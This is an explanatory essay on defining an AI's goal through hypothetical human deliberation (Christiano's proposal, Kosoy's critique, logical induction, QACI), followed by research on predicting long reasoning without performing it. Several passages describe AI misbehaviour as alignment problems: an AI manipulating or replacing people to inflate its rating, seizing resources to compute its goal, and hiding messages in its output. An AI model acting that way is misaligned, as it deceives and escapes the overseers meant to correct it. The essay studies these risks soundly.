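Any simplification of the person being modeled is partly an ethical decision. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out of a simulated brain. But the capacity to go hungry may also be part of what makes people care about others who are hungry.

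Christiano didn't think anyone should build an AI with this goal. He called the proposal inadequate as a solution to the control problem, but thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. The precise definition also lets critics object to specific parts of the proposal.

### Acting without the verdict

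The AI is supposed to choose whatever gives U the highest *expected* value, given what it can work out about the person. It isn't supposed to run the deliberation itself, which nobody could do. Christiano later said that he considered exact predictions of very long deliberation infeasible, and that maximising U under uncertainty was the right way to understand an approximate prediction.

This is easier to understand if the person judges actions one at a time. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano defines the value of an action as how good he would judge it after idealised reflection. That reflection needs to be only as wise as the AI, as in his example of the diamond in one of two boxes.

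Suppose a system manages Dana's affairs while she considers moving, and it receives an offer for her flat. The sale would be irreversible. It scores +1 if she would approve of it after long deliberation and −1 if she would object, and keeping the flat scores 0. The system thinks there is a 0.6 chance that she would approve, so selling now is worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.

If the system could wait for her verdict at a cost of 0.05, it would sell only if she approved. Waiting is then worth

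0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.05 = 0.55.

More generally, if p is the chance of approval and c is the loss from delay, selling now is worth 2p − 1 and waiting is worth p − c. Waiting is better whenever the chance of a mistake, 1 − p, is greater than c. If c is 0.05, the system should sell at once only if it is more than 95% sure of approval.

In the 2012 proposal the verdict never arrives, so all that waiting can bring is better evidence. Suppose that for the same 0.05 the system can ask Dana to think for a week, and that her answer will match her final verdict with probability a, whichever way that verdict goes. If the system sells only when she says yes, the plan is worth

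0.6a − 0.4(1 − a) − 0.05 = a − 0.45.

At a = 0.8 this comes to 0.35, which is still better than 0.2. The week is worth having as long as a is above 0.65, so even a fairly unreliable hint justifies keeping the flat a little longer.

The best argument for the approach is that the system is careful with Dana's flat and consults her without being told to. It does both because it is uncertain what she would conclude and expects to learn more. A simulation or direct predictor that reported only the more likely answer would output "yes", and a system that relied on it would sell the flat.

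The protection depends on accurate probabilities. If the system puts the chance of approval at 0.97 when the evidence supports only 0.6, it will sell immediately, because a 3% risk of a mistake is less than the 5% loss from waiting. It will estimate the sale's value at 0.94, when it is worth only 0.2.

### How the AI could know anything about U

Christiano argues in his post that a capable AI would assign reasonable probabilities. People can't calculate U either, but they can be fairly sure that the virtual person would disapprove of torturing people. If the AI can reason as well as people do, it can reach the same conclusion and avoid torture from the start.

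An AI may not be able to draw every conclusion about U that people can. One reader raised this objection with a variation on the proposal in which the AI receives only a cryptographic hash of the brain recordings, a short code from which nobody can recover the original in practice. The definition could start with a brute-force search for the recordings that produce this code, so U would be the same number. People who knew where the code came from would still be confident that torture scores badly, but the AI could not work that out from the formal definition alone.

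Christiano answered that the AI wouldn't have to rely on the definition alone. It could notice that people are good at predicting other people, and either copy their method or ask them. The reader doubted that this would work early on, when the AI might have too little computing power to build a usable model of a human even from the plain recordings. It also wasn't clear what the AI would ask, since nobody knows how to express "torture" in the formal terms of the definition.

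It would be dangerous for an AI to become powerful before it understood what people would object to. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computers, and one reader suggested that the AI might use up the universe trying to calculate U. Another thought this unlikely, because an AI that could see that taking over the world would help could probably also see that it should avoid destroying anything in the process. That reader was more worried that an AI with realistic computing power would never manage to do anything.

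### Which conclusions can be predicted

In 2016 Christiano argued about this online with a critic. The critic was almost certainly Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician working on AI alignment, since the argument relied on her theory of "optimal predictors". An optimal predictor is an efficient procedure whose estimates are as good as those of any other efficient procedure. The critic objected that such predictors are available only for certain functions, and that U is probably not one of them.

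The functions Kosoy had in mind are "generatable", which means that someone can efficiently produce questions together with their answers. Factoring, for example, is very hard when the number is the product of two large primes, but picking two such primes and multiplying them is easy and gives both a problem and its solution. Anyone can make millions of such problems with their solutions and train a predictor on them. The predictor may still be poor at factoring, but training will bring it as close to the right answers as an efficient procedure can get.

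Kosoy argued that, for an arbitrary function, the predictor would need outside help that is as hard to produce as the function itself. The 2012 deliberation looked like such a case. Nobody can produce even one example of a question paired with the conclusion a person would reach after centuries with an unlimited computer. Kosoy also saw no structure in the simulation that would make it easier to predict than an arbitrary program of the same length.

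Christiano agreed that an optimal predictor for U was almost certainly out of reach, and that no obvious way of training an AI on examples would work. He said this made him pessimistic about such abstract goals. But he thought Kosoy's standard was too strict, because people can pursue goals they can't compute. A trustee who promises to spend a fund as historians in the year 3000 would think best can't consult those historians, but can still avoid losing the money, learn what historians tend to admire, and put off irreversible decisions. Christiano argued that an AI only has to pursue U "to the best of its abilities", and needs to be really good only at practical steps such as protecting itself and gathering resources, where it can get feedback.

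Kosoy replied that people can do this only for special goals. Mathematicians have a feeling for which statements are likely to be true because proofs keep correcting their guesses, so they have reason to trust it only for statements with fairly short proofs or refutations.

The trustee example shows that someone can act sensibly on a goal without computing it. But nobody will ever find out whether the historians approve, so the example gives no evidence about how well the trustee meets their standard. Kosoy's objection is strongest for the parts of U that depend on surprising discoveries late in the deliberation. It is weaker for torture, because thousands of years of shorter deliberations have given people some idea of what longer ones would conclude.

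Kosoy also proposed inferring a person's goals from behaviour instead. Researchers would generate artificial agents, each with a known utility function, and train an algorithm to recover the function from what the agent does. Because they would choose each function first, as with the primes, they could produce as many examples as they liked. They would then apply the algorithm to people. Kosoy expected this to find what a person would want after long deliberation without anyone describing the deliberation.

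Christiano thought the alternative ran into the same difficulty. For the training to carry over, the AI would have to be unable to tell the artificial agents from people. An AI can see that people solve Sudoku puzzles even if it can't solve them itself, so the artificial agents would have to solve them too. By the time anyone could make agents like that, they would already have built AI powerful enough to need alignment.

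Kosoy suggested giving the artificial people the solutions to their puzzles. For example, the program could fill in a Sudoku grid, blank out some squares, and show the artificial person the completed grid. Christiano replied that this doesn't work for some puzzles. In certain logic problems, a puzzle built around a solution looks different from one that arose at random, so the AI could tell the artificial people from real ones. Kosoy saw no obvious reason why such problems couldn't exist, but had no definite example that met all the conditions. Kosoy also thought that learning to predict agents who solve them might be impossible for any method.

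Christiano had a second objection, which applies even if the AI knows the utility function. Suppose someone strongly dislikes having messages hidden in an AI's output. A well-hidden message looks exactly like random noise, so knowing about this preference doesn't help anyone tell which outputs contain one. Kosoy's answer was to consider only utility functions that the trainers can estimate once they see the action. That solves the problem for those functions, but nobody has shown that human values are among them.

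Kosoy and Christiano didn't settle the dispute. But during the exchange Kosoy came to think that using hypothetical deliberation to rank actions might be viable after all, and Christiano accepted that it would be useful to understand such goals better in theory.

### What logical induction guarantees

Later in 2016, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues published *Logical Induction*, which gives a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Since the output of a program is a mathematical fact, the theory also covers forecasts of unfinished calculations.

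"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 40 cents means a probability of 40%. Each day a slow but reliable process proves a few more statements, and traders buy and sell shares using efficiently computable strategies. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a procedure for setting prices that no such trader can exploit, and the paper shows how to build one.

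Suppose a simple program produces an endless list of true statements, each of which takes far longer to prove than the one before. If the market kept pricing new statements at 40 cents, a trader who had spotted the pattern could buy one share in each and make 60 cents every time. The trader's gains would be unlimited, so the prices must rise. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1, even if that statement isn't proved until long afterward.

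A corresponding result covers statements in which an efficient trader can find no pattern. If a tenth of them are true, their prices approach 10 cents, which seems like the right sort of probability for the claim that some very remote digit of π is a 7.

These results show that it makes sense to assign well-founded probabilities to the outcomes of unfinished calculations. An AI that reasons about U can therefore follow a coherent standard instead of treating every answer as equally likely until it has run the program.

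But the guarantees hold only in the limit. A trader who makes 60 cents on each of the first thousand statements earns $600, which doesn't count as exploitation because the gain is limited. The market could misprice the first trillion statements and still satisfy the definition. The theorems give no date by which the prices must be good, and the procedure in the paper is far too slow for practical use.

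The strongest results concern long lists of similar statements, where the market has time to learn. This is a serious limitation for U, which is a single number from a single deliberation. The price of one particular statement about U will eventually settle down, but this might happen only after the AI has had to decide about the flat. An AI could look for patterns in shorter deliberations, such as how people's views change over an hour or a week, but the theory doesn't guarantee that those patterns continue for centuries. Kosoy's objection therefore still applies, because both theories need something to learn from.

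### Deliberation by real people

Christiano later proposed that the deliberation take place in the actual future instead of the imaginary environment. He wanted an AI that keeps people safe, lets them deliberate however they like, preserves as many options as possible in the meantime, and does what they want once they have made up their minds. He then looked for a utility function that would make this the best policy even for an AI with very little idea of what people would decide.

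He gave two reasons for the change. First, an AI capable of gaining power might not be able to reason about the 2012 definition. Any such AI has to predict the real future and the people in it, so it should find questions about them easier. Second, the hypothetical people lead lives very unlike anyone's real life, so they might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions.

In one version, people deliberate for a very long time and then rate the behaviour of an AI that operates among them. If the AI's score were simply whatever they concluded, the easiest way for it to get a high score would be to manipulate or replace them. The earlier proposal avoided this by cutting the deliberation off from any input.

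Christiano's remedy was to add a second kind of judgment. At short intervals, such as every hour, the person looks at how they have changed and estimates what share of their value was lost. The AI's utility is the final rating multiplied by the share that remained after each hour's change. If a typical hour loses one part in a million, about 92% is left after ten years, which is 87,600 hours. If it loses one part in 100,000, only 42% is left. An hour in which the AI kills the person and replaces them with an obedient robot multiplies everything by 0, so no later rating can make up for it. If the AI added up the hourly scores instead, enough good hours could outweigh the murder.

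Christiano saw many problems with this way of combining the numbers but thought the general direction was promising. The people making the hourly judgments have to detect tampering, but they don't have to settle what anyone ultimately values. To detect tampering, they need to understand whatever the AI understands about its effects on people. Most of Christiano's work at the time was about how to meet this demanding requirement.

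*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, includes a related version of this idea. Each person says what they want for their own future, or passes the decision to someone slightly later in time whom they trust. The AI works out where this chain would lead and uses the result to judge its present options. Ideally, everyone in the chain is so similar to the people who will really exist that none of them ever thinks they are in a thought experiment.

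People at the end of the chain may prefer to keep quiet about past mistakes, out of self-interest. If they realise that something went wrong centuries earlier and say so, the AI will choose a different course today, and they will never exist. Christiano said it wasn't clear how to deal with this problem. A critic also pointed out that the chain may lead into futures the AI considers very unlikely, and that an AI can be good at gaining power without being good at predicting those futures.

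One of Christiano's readers argued that the older version, an isolated, hypothetical deliberation, is more robust because the AI can't damage it. An AI that starts with poor predictions can correct them as it calculates more, since its mistakes don't change the right answer. But if it acts on poor predictions about real people, it may change what they conclude.

### Counterfactual intervals

The best-developed proposal of this kind since then is question-answer counterfactual intervals, or QACI, from the alignment organisation Orthogonal. Tamsin Leake devised it partly out of dissatisfaction with PreDCA, a later proposal by Kosoy in which the AI works out mathematically who its user is and what that user's utility function is. Leake found it hard to predict whether the mathematics would pick out the part of a person's mind whose goals ought to count.

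QACI starts with a real event. A user receives a file containing a question, works on it for a limited time, perhaps a day, and saves an answer. The AI's goal refers to what the answer file would have contained if the question file had been different, so a single real day defines the user's answer to every possible question. A question can contain the notes from an earlier answer, so a series of such days can add up to a long deliberation (about 36,500 days for a century). Orthogonal's *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* lists the method as a possible implementation of long reflection and of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

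As in the 2012 proposal, the AI reasons about how the days would turn out without simulating them. The user is an ordinary person on an ordinary day, so nobody has to be imagined spending a century in a box. But someone who has to continue from a stranger's notes each morning may lose track of the reasoning, as in HCH.

In *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson build the mathematics step by step and say they believe most of the critical details are in place. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* suggests that the method could leave the choice of a decision theory to the user's hypothetical reflection, much as Christiano had proposed in *Indirect decision theory*. That would spare researchers a difficult problem, but the AI would still need some way to make decisions before it had a good idea of the user's answer.

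Unlike the 2012 version, QACI also has to pick out the question file and the answer file from a mathematical description of the whole world, a difficulty Orthogonal calls the blob location problem. Computers keep many copies of a file. If the definition picks out a backup of the question that the user never opened, changing that copy doesn't change what the user reads, so every question gets the answer the user gave to the original one.

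## Can the result of long reasoning be known without doing the reasoning?

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, argued that anything able to predict two weeks of a person's thought has to be about as good at planning as the person. She was developing an idea of her colleague Nate Soares and wasn't fully convinced of it. The argument starts from the fact that people plan their own thinking. Someone with a hard question recognises roughly what kind of question it is, picks an approach, has a thought, and uses the result to decide what to think about next. Over two weeks, how far they get depends heavily on how well they make these choices.

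A predictor has to make similar choices. Suppose Taylor is working on a mathematical problem that she can solve only by breaking it into parts. A system predicting her answer, which is presumably correct, might also break the problem into parts. If it picks unhelpful parts, it will fail unless it has an enormous amount of hardware. So to predict her well, it must choose its steps at least as competently as she chooses hers, though the steps may be completely different. Taylor thought this was clear for predicting two weeks of thought, but much less clear for predicting a minute, where recognising a familiar pattern might be enough. She also thought that some hard predictions need only simple planning. A weather model might have to select which clouds to simulate in detail, but a crude rule for selecting them would still give decent forecasts. She didn't expect crude rules to be enough to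 predict someone doing original research for more than an hour.

The person Taylor was debating replied that even if a predictor needs to plan, nobody has to build planning into it. People who train a system to predict the weather don't give it a special faculty for weather, and a general learning system could pick up planning from examples in the same way. Taylor agreed that a system could learn to plan without anyone understanding how. She still worried about a system that planned very well but was mediocre at working out the person's goal. It might predict correctly throughout its training and later produce a competent plan for the wrong goal.

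Both of them assumed that predicting two weeks of original thought requires a lot of thinking. Whether that is true is partly a mathematical question.

### What mathematics rules out

No method can shorten every calculation. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. It implies, for example, that for an input of n symbols, a program can solve some problems in about n³ steps that no program can solve in n² steps.

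The idea behind the proof is easy to apply to predictors. Suppose someone claims to have a predictor that needs only a thousand steps to work out what any program will answer within a million. We write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own text and then gives the opposite answer. Our program finishes in little more than a thousand steps, well within the million, and the prediction about it is wrong. (People can do this too. If someone tells Dana that she will end up moving, she may stay just to prove them wrong.)

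But the theorem rules out only a shortcut that works in every case, not a shortcut for one particular question, such as whether Dana will decide to move. The right prediction is either yes or no, and a program that prints the right word needs hardly any steps. The difficulty lies in finding out which word to print, and the theorem doesn't establish how difficult that is.

More specific results apply to transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes every part of the input at once. A single pass can therefore involve a huge amount of computation, but only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the question is. If the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, a practice called chain of thought, each new pass can build on the text already written. Writing a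 thousand words adds at least a thousand passes, one after another.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much chain of thought adds to what a transformer can solve. In one pass, a transformer can solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, where depth is the number of logic gates a signal passes through in sequence. Under standard assumptions, this excludes some simple-sounding tasks, such as checking whether any route leads from one point to another in an arbitrarily large network of one-way streets.

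If a transformer writes roughly log n steps before answering a question of n symbols (ten steps for a thousand symbols), it gains little, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where this would help. About n steps are enough to follow any process with a fixed number of possible states. If the number of steps may grow as any power of n, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a power of n. The proofs that written steps help assume a slightly modified transformer.

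They also prove a limit on what written steps can achieve. A Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can do whatever a transformer does with t written steps in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input. By the time hierarchy theorem, a transformer writing t steps therefore can't solve every problem that a Turing machine can solve in t³ steps, as long as t is at least n. So a model can't fit arbitrarily long reasoning into a short text.

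Part of the case against the single pass rests on unproven beliefs. As Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, nobody has proved that fixed-depth circuits can't solve every problem that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, though most experts strongly doubt that they can. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) do prove one limit of the single pass in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A transformer that stores its numbers to a fixed number of digits can't tell in one pass whether an arbitrarily long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, but it can if it writes "odd" or "even" after each symbol.

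All these results are about inputs that grow without limit, so we can't use them to determine whether a particular network has enough layers for a particular question.

### Cups, weekdays and Rule 110

If each of 1,000 instructions rearranges a row of five numbered cups, the obvious way to find where cup 1 ends up is to follow it through the whole list. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this kind of problem. In most settings, the models that answered in one pass were right about 20% of the time, no better than picking one of the five positions at random. Models that wrote down the arrangement after each instruction solved the task.

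Written steps helped because the models could build on earlier results, not just because the steps gave them more to learn from. The researchers tested this by training other models to produce the same intermediate arrangements without being able to read them back, and those models did much worse.

A similar problem uses days of the week instead of cups. We start on a Monday and move forward by each number of days in a list of 1,000 numbers. The list is just as long, but its order doesn't matter, so we don't have to work through it from beginning to end. We can count how often each number occurs, add everything up, and find the day from the remainder after dividing by seven. In the experiments, even transformers with few layers solved a problem like this in one pass for lists of moderate length, if their training included the intermediate results.

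The same calculation can be short for one predictor and long for another, because some shortcuts depend on knowing a particular fact. If we start with 3 and repeatedly square it, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 7 each time, the results are 2, 4, 2, 4 and so on. We can tell from this pattern that the millionth result is 4 without doing a million squarings. If the divisor is instead the product of two very large primes, anyone who knows the primes can jump ahead in a similar way, but nobody else knows a method much faster than doing the squarings one by one.

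The cups don't need 1,000 steps in sequence either. With enough helpers, one person can combine instructions 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while another combines 3 and 4, and so on. That leaves 500 rearrangements, then 250, and after ten rounds only one. The experiments on iterated amplification used the same kind of halving for their card-shuffling puzzle. The number of rounds grows with the list, so a network with a fixed number of layers will still fail if the list is long enough, but a million instructions would take only 20 rounds.

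Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call a problem inherently serial only if this sort of teamwork fails as well, meaning that no circuit of reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. One example is Rule 110, which starts with a row of black and white cells. Eight rules determine the colour of each cell in the next row from the colours of the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. Nobody knows a general way to find the colour of a cell in the millionth row without going through the rows before it, and most computer scientists believe no fast way exists.

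Liu and colleagues propose that many problems of practical importance are inherently serial, including mathematical questions and long sequences of decisions. If so, adding parallel processors won't be enough to solve them. They cite experiments in which one long chain of reasoning did better than a majority vote among several shorter chains with the same total length. This result fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because voting is only one way to use parallel computing, and a fairly crude one.

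They also acknowledge two limits that matter for predicting people. A problem counts as inherently serial because of its hardest cases, but most cases that come up in practice may have shortcuts. An approximate answer may also be easy to find even if the exact one isn't. They add that a coarse question can be much easier than a detailed one, just as it is easier to show that a large number has factors than to find them. Likewise, it could be easy to predict whether Dana will move even if nobody can predict what she will be thinking on the ninth day. A predictor that can't finish the calculation can still give odds, and logical induction shows that such odds can be principled.

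### Chess without search

Chess programs such as Stockfish choose a move by searching through a vast number of possible continuations. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of the result a network can predict without searching. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, spending 50 milliseconds per move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They then trained transformers to predict these estimates from only the position and the move. To play, a transformer rates every legal move and picks the one with the highest rating, with no explicit search through the replies.

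The largest transformer, with 16 layers and 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Memorization can't explain the transformer's score, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. The transformer also reached a rating of 2895 against people in blitz, a fast form of chess, on the website Lichess.

The transformer did worse against other programs. In a tournament among them, its rating was 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish it had learned from. At that gap, it should take about 9% of the points against that version. Increasing the network's size from 9 million adjustable numbers to 136 million raised the tournament rating by 234 points, but doubling the size again added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that perfect distillation was still out of reach.

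They described the networks' play against people as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid that term because nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls of serious tournament chess. The games against people were blitz, so the human opponents didn't have time for long reasoning either.

Comparing a network's play with and without search is the clearest measure of what is lost by relying on a single pass through the network. Leela Chess Zero's network scored 2292 when it played the move it rated highest, and 2858 when it also ran 400 simulated continuations. Training can recover a little of the loss. Miłosz and colleagues took a newer Leela network, trained to imitate how a search divides its effort among the moves, and improved it by having it play against itself without search. Its score on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to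 94.9%, and its score on forced checkmates in four moves rose from 77% to 81%.

A version trained only on puzzles made the largest gains on puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in actual play. Unlike most positions, puzzles have a single winning move. A predictor of human conclusions could fail in the same way if its developers trained it only on questions with clear-cut answers.

A network that plays without search may still look ahead a little. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that such networks compute good future moves internally. In some puzzles, the winning move emerges in the middle layers before the last layer replaces it with a safer one. Sixteen layers allow a few steps of something like reasoning, so a large network that answers immediately may be a less clear case of direct prediction than Goldberg's formulas.

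All of this took an extraordinary amount of data. At 50 milliseconds each, the estimates add up to 8,864 days of Stockfish's time, which is manageable because many computers can share the work. If each of them had been a five-hour human deliberation, they would have taken about 38 million years of full-time work. Chess is therefore good evidence that a network can absorb most of the results of a long calculation, but only when finished examples are almost free. (Predicting which move a human player will choose is a different task, for which people have built different programs.)

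### Language models that answer at once

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) made the same comparison for ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, giving two small language models 25 kinds of task. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 69% correct with written reasoning and 46% when it had to answer directly. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the averages were 77% and 52%. On some tasks, though, models do better without written reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas changed only how they asked the question, so a model trained specifically to answer directly might lose less accuracy.

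They also found that pushing the model's internal state in a certain direction just before it began to answer raised accuracy to 85% and 86%. That is higher than with written reasoning, and it took a tenth of the text. However, they calculated a separate direction for each question, using reasoning that the model had already written about that question and checking which internal states led to the correct answer. The method therefore works only if the reasoning has already been done and the answer is known. The finding shows that the model can answer many questions correctly without long reasoning, but not how to find the right direction for a new question.

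Other methods shorten the reasoning instead of removing it. *ExpThink* (2026) trains a model to reason briefly and presents eight examples comparing long and short reasoning. Both reach the correct answer in three examples, and only the short reasoning does in the other five. These examples show that long reasoning can include unnecessary steps and steps that lead to a wrong answer, but they don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose them.

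The steps don't have to be in words, either. *TAC-CoT* (2026) describes a model that alternates between written steps and unwritten, internal ones. Adding one internal step to each stretch of reasoning raised its average accuracy from 42.0% to 44.9%, and adding three raised it to 45.4%. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a transformer running its layers repeatedly can do any deterministic computation that written reasoning can, in the same number of rounds. The steps help because each can use the results of earlier ones. Li and colleagues point to an experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots as long as the reasoning would have been, and did no better than when it answered directly.

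Sometimes a model can answer without reasoning because its input already contains the work. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model reads several candidate solutions to a problem and gives a final answer. Training it to skip its own written reasoning made it only slightly less accurate. For the same reason, predicting Dana's conclusion from her notes at the end of the first week would probably be easier than predicting it from the question alone.

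Notes can mislead a learner, however, if their author already knew the conclusion. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model learned less from another model's written reasoning if the model writing it was given the correct answer. The trained model scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, than it did when the reasoning was written without the answer. Most of the drop came from texts that stated the answer early instead of deriving it. People often write down their reasons after they have made up their minds, so records of human deliberation could similarly harm a model trained to imitate the steps.

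### Two weeks of human thought

Two weeks of deliberation contain about 200,000 thoughts, at eight hours a day and one thought every two seconds. Far fewer may have to happen in sequence. The Moscow question has a chain of only four steps, because Dana needs the position of the hour hand to get the angle, the angle to get the product, and the product to make the comparison. She can recall the population at any point before she multiplies. If she is deciding whether to move, the order matters much less, as it did for the man choosing a flat. Order matters more for a mathematician working on a proof, since the second week's work may make no sense without a result from the first.

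Much deliberation also repeats itself, and a process can take many steps it doesn't need. Diffusion models, for example, generate images by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time, often over hundreds of steps. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed-depth circuit could solve any problem that such a model solves reliably, however many steps the model takes. In practice, developers have trained versions that need only one to four steps, with little loss of quality.

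How much a predictor can learn from someone's early thoughts depends on how often the person changes their mind later. Suppose Dana leans towards moving after the first day. If the chance that she reverses her view is 10% on the second day and halves every day after that, the chances add up to less than 20%. Her view after one day then has at least an 80% chance of being her conclusion, however long she continues. But if the chance of a reversal stays at 10% every day, the probability that she holds the same view after 13 more days is

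(1 + 0.8^13)/2 ≈ 0.53,

and her early view tells us almost nothing.

The little available evidence suggests that people often settle early. In the study by Evans and colleagues, participants who were confident at first tended not to change their judgments, and Rohin Shah's forecast changed little after hours of further work. But those deliberations lasted minutes or hours, and nobody seems to have measured how often people reverse their conclusions over weeks of hard thought.

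Following the reasoning helps when a later reversal has causes that someone could work out in advance. Suppose a historian will discover in the second week that a crucial document is a forgery, because its paper is too recent. A predictor that misses the forgery will probably get her conclusion wrong, and finding it requires knowing which documents to check. Taylor's argument works best in cases like this. Even frequent reversals don't always make a long computation worthwhile, though. If Dana's view changes with her mood or with whom she happens to meet, a perfect simulation could only show that the odds are about even, and a direct predictor can give the same odds immediately.

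If such a predictor wrote 100 words a second and used 20 words per thought, it could get through 200,000 thoughts in about 11 hours instead of two weeks. This speed is consistent with the results about serial problems, which limit only how many steps can be skipped.

The steps also don't have to be the ones a person would take. Combining 1,000 rearrangements in pairs gives the same answer as following a cup through the list, though hardly anyone would do it that way in their head. Stockfish examines far more chess positions than any human player. Reasoning about chess in words is probably closer to what people do, but it has been much less successful for machines. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports no known case, as of April 2026, of a language model reaching competition level that way. In medicine, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) describes a model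 that learned from another model's written reasoning and then gave better answers but worse individual steps. A check of how its preferred answer changed along the way ruled out the simplest version of the explanation that it had picked the answer beforehand and added the steps only for show.

A predictor could reproduce some of Dana's mistakes without taking her steps. It could work out the Moscow product by any method, then allow for a 60% chance that she forgets the millions. This works because the slip comes near the end and has a known effect on the answer. Over two weeks, she could slip at thousands of points, and an early slip might change which questions she asks next. The predictor might then have to follow her reasoning fairly closely to predict her conclusion.

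## Do models that reproduce human thinking predict people better?

If a predictor sometimes has to follow Dana's reasoning to get her conclusion right, giving it human-like steps should make it more accurate. The cleanest test is to run the same model with and without those steps and compare both sets of predictions with what people did. Chess researchers have run this test several times, because online players leave an unusually complete record of their decisions.

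### Imitating chess players

A chess player recognises some good moves at a glance and finds others by working out what would happen next. A network that outputs a move in one pass mostly relies on recognition. Adding a search through the possible replies lets it do something like working out what would happen next.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a family of chess networks that learned to predict the moves people play instead of the best moves. Each of the nine versions learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one rating band. The bands ranged from 1100 to 1900, and the average rating on the site was about 1525. The test used 10,000 other games from each band. It left out each player's first five moves, which many people know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock. The score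 was the share of the remaining positions, about 500,000 per band, in which the model's first choice was the move the person played.

Stockfish, which looks for the best move, matched people's moves 33% to 41% of the time. Chess sites often weaken Stockfish for human opponents by limiting how far ahead it can look, but the strongest versions best predicted players at almost every level, including weak ones. Leela reached 46% and Maia almost 53%. Each version of Maia did best on players near the level it was trained on.

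Maia made these predictions without any search. Its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points when it explored ten continuations before choosing, because search favors winning moves and people often play other moves.

### A penalty for leaving human habits

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that search could help if it stayed close to what people usually play. Suppose an imitation network gives each move a probability τ(a), which we can call the player's habit, and a search estimates the move's value Q(a). The method looks for new probabilities π that make

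Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ·D(π, τ)

as large as possible. The first term rewards good moves. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the new probabilities equal the old ones and grows as they move apart, and λ sets how much a departure costs. The best choice is to make π(a) proportional to

τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose the habit is to capture a pawn 70% of the time, retreat a knight 29.9% of the time and make a strange sacrifice 0.1% of the time. The search finds that the capture loses a piece, and it values the three moves at −0.2, 0.2 and 0.25. With λ = 1, the capture is still the most likely move, at 61%. With λ = 0.2, the retreat rises to 76%, but the sacrifice gets only 0.3%, even though it is the best move. The search has made the losing capture less likely, while a move that hardly any person would consider remains rare. As λ approaches 0, the habit matters less, and eventually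 the model plays the best move.

Jacob and colleagues used this formula in the board game Diplomacy. In chess and Go, they used a standard search with a similar built-in penalty and varied a setting that controls how strongly the search is pulled towards habit. Each search covered 50 continuations. The table gives the percentage of moves predicted correctly, and the pull towards habit weakens from left to right.

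| Players | No search | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

The same search can therefore make predictions better or worse. It barely improves predictions for weak players, and a setting that works well for players rated 1900 makes predictions worse for players rated 1100. We would expect this if stronger players calculate more.

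The gain also grew with the time people had to think. For players rated 1900, search added 0.8 points in games where each side had three minutes, 1.3 with five minutes, 1.7 with ten, and 2.2 with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. The last figure is uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.6, but the trend fits the idea that reproducing the steps matters more for slower judgments. Even the slowest of these games leave little time to deliberate. Over 40 moves, they allow each player less than 40 seconds per move, compared with 4.5 seconds in a three-minute game.

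In Diplomacy, where seven players choose their moves at the same time, search with the penalty made the model a stronger player but did not clearly improve its predictions of people.

### When a small gain per move decides the game

A gain of one percentage point can accompany a large difference in game results. With the setting that best predicted players rated 1900, Maia with search scored 88% of the points in games against Maia without search.

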